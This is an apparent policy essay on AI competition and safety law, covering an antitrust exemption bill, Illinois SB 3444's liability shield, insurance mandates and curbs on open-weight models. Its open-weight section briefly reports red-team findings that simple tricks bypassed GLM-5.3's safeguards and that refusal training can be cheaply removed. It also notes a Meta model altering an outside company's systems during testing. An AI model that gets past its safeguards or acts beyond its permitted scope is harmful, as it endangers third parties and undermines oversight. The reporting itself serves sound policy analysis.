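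The labs have more freedom to cooperate on the first two rows of the table. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The Justice Department can review a planned collaboration and say in a letter whether it intends to challenge the plan. ProMarket notes that the department quickly issued several such letters for collaborations among medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that a letter makes a later lawsuit much less likely but doesn't rule one out. Under laws from 1984 and 2004, research ventures and standards bodies that notify the government can also avoid triple damages, and the government publishes the notices.

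Legal uncertainty can still discourage useful cooperation, because a cautious company may hold back even if it would win in court, as Lawfare has argued. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives the example of distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. The article says American labs are not working together to stop Chinese labs from copying their models this way.

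### The Banks-Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff introduced a bill on July 23, seven weeks before Amodei's essay. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Banks's office, presents it as a defense against Chinese espionage. The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), is much broader. One clause would let companies share information and assistance about serious AI security risks, such as stolen models, help with weapons, and loss of control. Another would let them agree to delay or limit the release, use, training or development of AI.

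For the second kind of agreement, the companies must first send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. If someone sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of the action had a purpose other than addressing the risk. This is a stricter test of motive than petitioners face, since the companies could lose the exemption over a memo about slowing down rivals.

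The bill does badly on control because the companies decide on the restriction themselves, and the department doesn't have to approve the notice or even answer it. The bill's statement that it does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts applies only to the clause on sharing information. Labs that agreed to deny a newcomer the use of their models might therefore argue that they were limiting "use" for safety. They would still have to prove that purpose, but the steel companies in the conduit case persuaded a jury that safety was part of their purpose.

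The exemption makes bad agreements hard to detect and stop. The department must keep the notices secret, so a start-up or customer may never learn why a product is late. The agreements have no time limit. The Attorney General can go to court to stop one, but if the companies have proved their purpose, the government must show that the agreement would probably increase AI security risks overall, and harm to competition isn't enough. For example, the exemption would protect a sincere six-month delay that prevented $50 million in expected damage but cost customers $400 million.

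The Defense Production Act, a national-security law, is a better model. It protects competitors from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements, but only after the Attorney General finds that no less restrictive agreement would achieve the same purpose. The government publishes the agreement and attends the meetings, and the protection expires unless officials renew it. Congress could attach those conditions to the clause on delays and leave the clause on threat reports largely as it is. Publishing every detail could reveal a weakness to attackers, so the department might withhold the technical description but publish the companies' names, the kind of restriction and its end date.

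## Limits on liability for AI disasters

The Banks-Schiff bill would protect AI labs from antitrust suits over their agreements with each other, while other proposals would protect them from suits by people their models injure. Liability doesn't require licenses or inspectors, and it lets a company find the cheapest way to prevent harm it would otherwise have to pay for.

Most American injury law rests on negligence, which means the victim has to show that the company was careless. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. Recklessness, or knowingly ignoring a serious risk, is much harder to prove than carelessness.

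Suppose a safeguard costs *c* a year and lowers the yearly chance of a disaster by Δp. The disaster would do harm *H*, and the company has assets *A*. Under strict liability, the safeguard pays for itself if

Δp × min(H, A) > c

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the two, because a company can't lose more than it has. Take a safeguard that costs $15 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $25 million of harm in an average year, so it is worth having. A company with $100 billion in assets would buy it. A lab with $1 billion would save only $5 million a year and wouldn't. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

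### Whether AI developers could pay

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examined how many frontier developers are judgment-proof. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research. Trout estimated that no company has more than about $20 billion of insurance against accidents, and asked which developers could pay that much themselves. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each has net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions. Smaller labs such as Mistral and Cohere plausibly could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were doubtful cases, because they would have had to raise the money from investors just after a disaster.

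Trout wrote in 2025, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $2 billion. By May 2026 it was $47 billion, so Anthropic, one of the doubtful cases, is now much less doubtful.

Trout had previously treated inability to pay as the industry's main problem, but was surprised to conclude that competition for customers seemed to matter more. Developers spend money fixing common errors because customers notice them, but preventing a rare catastrophe wins hardly any sales. Trout doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. That is a guess about two people, but if it is right, the threat of lawsuits improves safety less than the formula predicts, even at companies that can pay.

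Liability also fails when victims can't prove what caused the harm. If a terrorist got help from three chatbots and a chemistry textbook, each developer could argue that the attack would have happened without its model. Harm that builds up slowly from many AI systems is even harder to trace to one company.

The party that pays may also not be the most at fault. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus injured an American, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, whatever its share of the blame.

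### Which firms heavy liability favors

Heavy liability doesn't always favor incumbents. With a 1% yearly chance of the $5 billion disaster, the company with $100 billion expects to pay $50 million a year. The same risk costs the lab with $1 billion only $10 million a year, because it can't pay more than it has. But that $10 million is a much larger share of the lab's assets, and a single judgment would put it out of business.

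Insurance can shift the advantage back to large companies. Business customers often won't deal with an uninsured supplier, and almost all current policies exclude the causes of the worst disasters, such as attacks that resemble war or failures of critical infrastructure. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few of them would sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6% to 10% of the amount insured. At those prices, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, which is 18% to 30% of revenue for a lab with $100 million in annual revenue. The largest companies can avoid the insurance market by setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent.

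Uncertainty about lawsuits can also make insurance unaffordable or unavailable. Ball recounts that this happened to American makers of vaccines, airplanes and sports equipment in the 1980s. A limit on liability could therefore help entrants, if they can qualify for it.

### What Illinois SB 3444 would protect

State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in February 2026. It would protect anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing. California's SB 1047 required a model to meet both thresholds.

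The protection applies to "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The developer would owe nothing for such a disaster unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

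In return, the developer has to publish two documents. One is a safety protocol that outlines how the developer tests for these dangers, what results would concern it, how it reduces the risks, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The other is a report summarizing the test results, published when the model comes out. The developer may redact trade secrets and other proprietary information from both.

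These conditions would do little to reduce harm. A developer could meet them by promising little, as it can under the state laws already in force. The protocol must say whether outsiders will test the model, but it can say that they won't. The developer has to follow the protocol before release, but the bill doesn't clearly remove the protection if the developer stops monitoring the model afterwards. A developer also needs no new documents for a model that it reasonably expects to be no more capable or dangerous than one it has already evaluated.

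Other clauses make the conditions even easier to meet. A developer with a similar protocol can qualify by accepting the European Union's code of practice, as OpenAI and Anthropic already have, by letting a federal agency test its models, or by complying with another state's similar law. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so Illinois might give them immunity for work they have to do anyway.

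The $1 billion damage threshold makes the incentives worse. A careless developer whose model did $900 million of damage could face ordinary lawsuits, but one whose model did $1.1 billion of damage could escape them. The size threshold also creates a bad incentive by giving a lab planning a $95 million training run a reason to spend more.

The bill therefore fails the harm test. It does badly on alternatives because a cap on damages or a duty to carry insurance would also limit a developer's losses without leaving victims unpaid. It does better on the tests that protect entrants, since a lab that can spend $100 million on computing can afford to write two documents and needs no help from competitors or approval from officials. It is weak on control because each developer writes its own conditions. It is also weak on correction, as nobody would check a protocol until a disaster had happened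 and the victims had sued. The protection has no end date, though it would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

Firms that build products on other companies' models are the most likely to suffer. A start-up that had never trained a frontier model could not qualify for the liability limit, however careful it was. If its product contributed to a disaster, victims who could not sue the model's developer would have more reason to sue the start-up. A competing bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), would instead allow product-liability suits against developers. It would treat a company that deploys a system as its developer if the company substantially changed the system or caused the harm by deliberately misusing it.

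SB 3444 has not become law. The Senate moved the committee deadline three times and sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker instead signed SB 315, the audit law, on July 6 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Victims can't sue under that law either, because only state officials enforce it, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

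### OpenAI for, Anthropic against

OpenAI said SB 3444 would reduce the risk of serious harm and still let people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). The company also hoped that state laws would shape a national framework. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* noted that OpenAI had mostly fought restrictive bills before promoting this permissive one.

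Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic backed SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and report incidents. It would also make them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

Two law professors sided with Anthropic on SB 3444. Anat Lior told Munis that companies doing highly dangerous work usually must pay for the harm they cause, whatever their state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Gabriel Weil objected that developers would get near-total protection for meeting a very weak requirement.

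Both companies would have qualified for the protection, so Anthropic opposed a bill that would have helped it. That makes its objection more credible, although opposing the bill also suited a company that advertises its concern for safety. OpenAI's support looks like an attempt to reduce its own legal risk rather than to keep out rivals, since any other frontier lab could have published the same documents.

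### Certification in exchange for protection

Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, the group that supports the FRONTIER Act, proposed a stricter bargain in 2025. As in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, a government commission would license competing private bodies, but developers would not have to join. Developers that met a body's standards and passed its yearly audit could not be sued for injuries that other people caused by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

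The main argument for this protection is that AI will be a basic technology like the telephone or electricity, and victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. Ball also argues that lawsuits compensate people inefficiently, since only about half the money reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries. Ball adds that juries with no expertise would end up writing the first AI safety standards in response to individual accidents.

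The comparison with telephones is weaker than it looks, because an AI model can supply the instructions for a weapon and its developer can train it to refuse, whereas a phone company only carries the conversation. But developers can't foresee every misuse, so there is a reasonable case for protecting them from liability if they have met a demanding standard.

The SAFE AI Act, the federal draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies, would instead make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. The table compares how the three proposals would probably treat a developer that had met their conditions.

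| Event | SB 3444 | Ball's proposal | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer uses a model to make a weapon that kills 150 people | Protected unless it acted intentionally or recklessly | Protected unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent | Ordinary injury law |
| A released model, acting on its own, breaks into hospital computers and does $2 billion of damage | Protected unless it acted intentionally or recklessly | Ordinary injury law, because nobody misused the model | Liable |
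| A criminal uses a model to steal $5 million | Ordinary injury law | Protected unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent | Ordinary injury law |

Liability has the strongest justification in the hospital case, because the developer is usually in the best position to prevent the harm. The case also resembles the real break-ins of summer 2026. The SAFE AI Act does well on harm here, but its effect on small labs would depend on whether victims had to prove carelessness and whether damages were capped. Unlimited strict liability would be hard to insure, which would hurt a new lab more than Google.

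Ball would also consider limiting the protection to harms below some size, such as $500 million in damage. For larger harms, a court might presume that a certified developer had been careful but let victims prove otherwise. This is nearly the reverse of SB 3444, which protects developers only from the largest disasters. It makes much more sense, because developers would get relief from ordinary misuse cases and victims of a catastrophe could still sue.

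Certification has a weakness in the firms it would attract. Suppose the yearly audit costs $3 million and a developer faces a 1% yearly chance of a misuse judgment larger than its assets. Joining saves it money only if

1% × A > $3 million

or when it has more than $300 million to lose. The developers with least to lose, which lawsuits already deter least, would have the weakest reason to join. Licensing several private bodies might lower the price, and a body for start-ups could write standards that suit them, so the proposal does fairly well on access.

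Ball's proposal is less convincing on how to correct lax oversight. If the commission revoked a private body's license for lax oversight, every developer that body had certified would lose its liability protection. Ball intends this to stop companies from choosing the most lenient body. But a careful start-up could lose its protection because a large developer certified by the same body was careless, and officials might hesitate to revoke the license of a body that had certified most of the industry.

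### Compulsory insurance

Mandatory insurance would also constrain firms with too few assets for liability to deter them. Trout recommends requiring it only of the few developers at the frontier, who would have to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude weapons or failures of critical infrastructure, and developers could not use captives (insurers they own). With so much to lose, an insurer would have reason to study the dangers, charge careless labs more, or refuse to cover a lab until it fixed a problem.

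Because insurers would probably not offer so much cover on their own, Trout wants the labs to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they didn't, the government would make insurance companies provide the cover jointly. American nuclear operators have a similar system. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up an institute that inspects their plants. Their mutual insurer requires them to belong to it and considers its inspections when setting premiums. Trout considers this unusually effective industry self-regulation, but federal regulators can still take away an operator's license.

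The mutual would have trouble passing the control test because the leading labs would own it and it would probably be the only source of the required insurance. A new lab would need a policy from its competitors before it could operate, and they could charge it a high price, citing its lack of a track record. Banning captives does remove one advantage of the richest companies, which could otherwise insure themselves and leave smaller labs with too few partners to share the risk. To keep the mutual open, the law could require it to accept any developer at published rates and let developers appeal to an insurance regulator. The amount of compulsory cover could also rise with a developer's activity, as Trout suggests for smaller firms.

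Insurers would find it hard to set those rates because there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from. Trout finds that they have priced known but uncertain dangers such as nuclear accidents fairly well, but the September 11 attacks caught them completely unprepared. Their first AI premiums would probably depend on rough measures such as the size of a company's operations. That would give developers little credit for being careful, but it would keep premiums low for a new lab with few customers.

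## Restrictions on open-weight models

Audits, insurance and emergency orders work only on a developer that still controls its model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the trained parameters, or weights. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, and American businesses use them because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading closed models. Restricting open-weight models could reduce a danger that the other regimes can't address. It would also hurt the leading labs' cheapest rivals, which makes it an especially useful safety rule for incumbents.

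### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Requests to a closed model usually pass through computers that its developer can monitor, so the developer can watch for attacks, ban accounts, fix weak safeguards or switch the model off. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that publishing the weights permanently removes these options. A model trained to refuse harmful requests still refuses them after publication, but anyone who has the weights can often undo that training. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, puts the cost of doing so at a few thousand dollars of computing.

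Attackers may not need to spend even that. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple tricks to get past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, between 64% and 100% of the time. The same tricks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government testers also found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

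A criminal who runs an open-weight model on a private server leaves no record with the model's maker. A security researcher told Axios that an attacker could work with "zero visibility to any provider or defender" (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

### How far the open models trail

The best closed models are still ahead of the best open ones, which gives defenders time to find and patch flaws before everyone has the same tools. The table compares the release date of each open model with that of a closed model that performed about as well.

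| Open-weight model | What the testers measured | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 70 short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | A simulated attack on a company network (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
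| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Building exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw (Anthropic) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 4 months |

For most of 2025, UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months between open-weight and closed models in hacking ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the source for the general comparison. If METR's trend for software tasks also held for these models, a lag of four to seven months would mean that the best closed models could complete tasks about two to four times as long as open-weight models could.

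Open-weight models' lag behind closed ones can shrink suddenly. In July, Kimi K3 took full control of its target in none of 41 exploit tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated network attack, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leaders, though it completed the attack once in ten tries, on an undefended network. GLM-5.3 appeared four weeks after K3. In Z.ai's own tests, it scored 54.4% on the same exploit benchmark, compared with 32.2% for K3 and 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai was worried enough to hold back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model.

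### Misuse and defense so far

The most serious case involving an open model was in South Korea, where an attacker breached several large banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October 2026. The House committees, citing public reports, say the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. In August, security researchers found that open-source AI agents took part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

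According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after its release (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is a little reassuring, but attackers who run a model privately leave few clues about which model they used, and serious attacks can take months to come to light.

Closed models were behind the best-documented break-ins of the summer, including OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, the safeguards on American models blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) recounts that the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware instead. Hugging Face analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that it said would usually take days, and no sensitive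 data left its servers.

That case shows that open models can help defenders, but not that they help defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks they are at least as likely to help attackers more. A bank with a small security team may take weeks to patch a flaw that a criminal can exploit the same day. The danger of open models therefore depends partly on how quickly ordinary organizations fix their software, which nobody has measured well.

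### The competition case

Open models let start-ups enter markets that need strong AI but not a new frontier model. On an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the open model GLM-5.3 scored 60 and cost $0.68 per task, while the closed model Claude Opus 5 scored 63 and cost $2.34. The savings are smaller against some other closed models, such as Grok 4.6, which scored 61 and cost $0.84 per task, though competition from open models may be one reason it is so cheap.

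On July 22, 2026, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies wrote that denying American start-ups these models would "entrench incumbents, and function as a tax on intelligence". The Atlantic Council reports that nearly half the founders who answered a survey of Y Combinator's network used open-weight models in their products. The survey covers one investor's network, but it suggests that a ban would hurt many entrants.

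Open-weight models have advantages besides price. A company that holds the weights can inspect and adapt the model and keep its data in-house, and the supplier can't change or withdraw that copy. A company with its own copy of an open model would have kept working through Anthropic's forced withdrawal in June. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) argues that a ban would legally protect a few American companies from competition and shield them from the consequences of their own lapses. American officials accuse Chinese labs of distilling, or copying, American models, often through fraudulent accounts. Stout points out that the American company hosting those accounts is in the best position to catch the fraud, and would have less reason to do so if the government banned the resulting product.

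The best economic argument for restrictions is that if competitors can match a $1 billion model within months and give the result away, investors may not fund the next one. Stout replies that Linux, a free operating system, didn't stop companies from making money on Android and cloud computing, and that customers will still pay for a better model if the difference is worth it. The House committees add that Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with state support, and that some of these developers' new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Stout doubts that a lab could recover its losses after giving its models away. The new licenses are some evidence against him, but companies can keep the unrestricted copies they already have, so the Chinese labs could raise prices only on newer models.

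### From OpenAI's proposal to the quarrel over warnings

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan. It described DeepSeek as subsidized and controlled by the Chinese state, and wanted the United States and its closest allies to ban Chinese models that threatened privacy and security. OpenAI argued partly that Chinese law can force DeepSeek to hand over users' data. That is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's own app, but a copy running on an American company's servers doesn't have to send anything to China. A spokesperson later said OpenAI did not want to restrict people's use of such models, and was proposing a condition for countries that wanted American chips.

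The argument returned when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Dean Ball, who had proposed legal protection for certified AI developers in 2025, was by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He wrote that open-weight models were "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they discourage investment in better ones. According to The AI Daily Brief, he also guessed that the administration would eventually see that, instead of banning Chinese models, it could direct agencies to create enough fear, uncertainty and doubt that regulated firms would back away from them on their own. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) quotes Ball as calling this "their best strategy".

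David Sacks, the former AI czar, questioned whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture that would benefit his new employer. Ball then denied recommending "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI", Axios reported. His first post can be read either way. It was a prediction, and "their best strategy" could mean the best one for an administration that had already decided to discourage these models. But the phrase sounds approving, and the word "ill-justified" in his later post does not rule out support for discouragement that he considers well justified.

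By Carpenter and Moss's standard, an employee's post doesn't prove that OpenAI intended or attempted capture. The other evidence about the closed labs is mixed. Uren relates that an anonymous source "close to the Trump administration" told Axios that leading labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Yet OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on July 23 that "having more models is a good thing". OpenAI then signed an industry letter defending open models, which Microsoft posted as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

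Anthropic didn't sign. Amodei called a ban protectionist and ineffective, but wanted tighter controls on chip exports, measures against distillation and safety tests for all capable models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that the signatories had commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Replit, a software company, builds its products on other companies' models.

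The measures officials discussed that month included trade blocklists, security warnings and a possible executive order, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* adds warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the Commerce Department had put none of the Chinese labs on its trade blocklist for distillation. The government had mainly limited what its own agencies may buy. A 2026 law restricts certain uses of DeepSeek's models but allows waivers, according to Pentagon official Emil Michael in an account carried by Webull.

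In September, Congress also advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbor for open weights. The FRONTIER Act counts the computing used in training, so it would cover developers whether or not they publish their weights. Its emergency power to suspend a model would do little about copies people had already downloaded.

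### Why a warning can work without being right

Suppose a bank saves $2 million a year by using a Chinese open model. A financial regulator sends every bank a letter about unspecified "risks" of such models. The bank's lawyers estimate that an investigation or a forced replacement would cost $50 million. If *p* is the chance that the regulator later objects, the bank drops the model when

p × $50 million > $2 million

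or when *p* is above 4%. The chance that the model is dangerous appears nowhere in the formula, just as the chance of persuading the FDA didn't matter to a drug company that petitioned only for delay. A letter from a regulator could easily raise *p* above 4%, even if the author of the letter never intended to investigate anyone.

A government warning about a Chinese open-weight model is harder to fight than a petition against a generic drug. The FDA has to answer the petition by a deadline, usually with public reasons. Nobody has to answer a warning, and a court has little to review if the warning orders nothing. The Chinese developer and any American start-up that sells a product built on the model lose customers without learning what they would have to fix. A closed lab that openly lobbied for the warning would probably have the same antitrust protection as the railroads that campaigned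 against truckers.

Official warnings can still be useful, and secrecy is sometimes necessary because releasing the evidence would expose an intelligence source. The House committees' own report has a classified annex. But officials can usually name the model version, the flaw and the uses it affects, and set a date to review the warning. If the evidence is secret, an inspector general could at least confirm that it exists.

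In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency issued a warning accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies listed the models each company had targeted and said only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware. They advised AI developers on how to detect and stop the copying. The warning gives a bank no evidence that running one of the six companies' models is unsafe, though a compliance officer might miss that.

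### Four possible rules

| Rule | Harm it could prevent | Effect on competition | How a firm could correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese open models | Some hacking, and hidden flaws in American products | Start-ups lose a cheap supplier, and American labs gain | A lawsuit |
| Vague official warning | Unclear | Regulated customers leave, whether or not the model is safe | Almost none |
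| Published test for every model | Release of models with dangerous abilities | Depends on the pass mark | A retest |
| Duties on companies that deploy a model | Data leaks, hidden flaws and faulty agents | Costs small firms more unless the duties rise with risk | An appeal to the regulator |

A ban on one country's models does poorly on the harm test, because the risk of misuse depends on what a model can do and who can get it. An attacker can strip the safeguards from an American open model as easily as from a Chinese one. The House committees do identify one danger that depends on origin, that a Chinese model may behave in ways ordinary tests don't detect. This matters most inside a power company or a government agency, so it supports limits there rather than everywhere.

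Opponents also say that a ban can't work, because criminals abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that most people get weights from platforms like Hugging Face and run them on rented servers, which American law can reach. The size of the models partly supports this. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so at one byte each it needs about 750 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. A determined group could still rent servers in another country. Stout also notes two legal obstacles. Putting a company on the trade blocklist doesn't stop an American from downloading its free model, and the main emergency-powers law exempts informational materials.

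The vague warning fails nearly every test. It doesn't identify a measurable harm, it has no deadline, and the firms it shuts out can't challenge it. Its only advantage over a ban is that officials can withdraw it quickly if they admit they were wrong.

A published test is the better alternative, and it needn't take long. British and American testers published their first results on Kimi K3 on July 23, a week after its release and four days before Moonshot published the weights. The White House's review apparently excludes open models at present. MacCarthy points to Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during testing. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and that alone could exempt the newer model from review.

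Setting the pass mark is difficult. Just Security proposes one assessment for American and Chinese models alike, which would remove the bias by country. But a fair test would examine each model as the public will receive it, so closed models would be tested with their safeguards and open models without them, because users can remove an open model's safeguards. Open models would then fail at a lower level of ability than closed ones. This reflects a real difference in risk, but it would also let closed labs sell abilities that their open rivals could not offer.

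A regulator could soften a restriction on open release by considering how long defenders have had the same ability. If the rule allowed release six months after a comparable closed model became available, GLM-5.2 would have had to wait about two months judging by the short hacking tasks, and hardly at all judging by the simulated attack. The delay would protect the closed labs' lead for a fixed time rather than indefinitely. It would not suit an ability that stays dangerous however long defenders have to prepare, such as helping to design a biological virus.

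Duties on deployers would cover what the test misses. They could require a hospital that lets a model read patient records to test it in that setting, limit what it can access and log what it does, regardless of who made the model. Such rules wouldn't stop criminals, who won't comply, but they would do little harm to competition as long as the regulator doesn't write them around features only closed models have. For example, a rule requiring every security team to use a model with its developer's safeguards switched on would have stopped Hugging Face from using the model that helped it.
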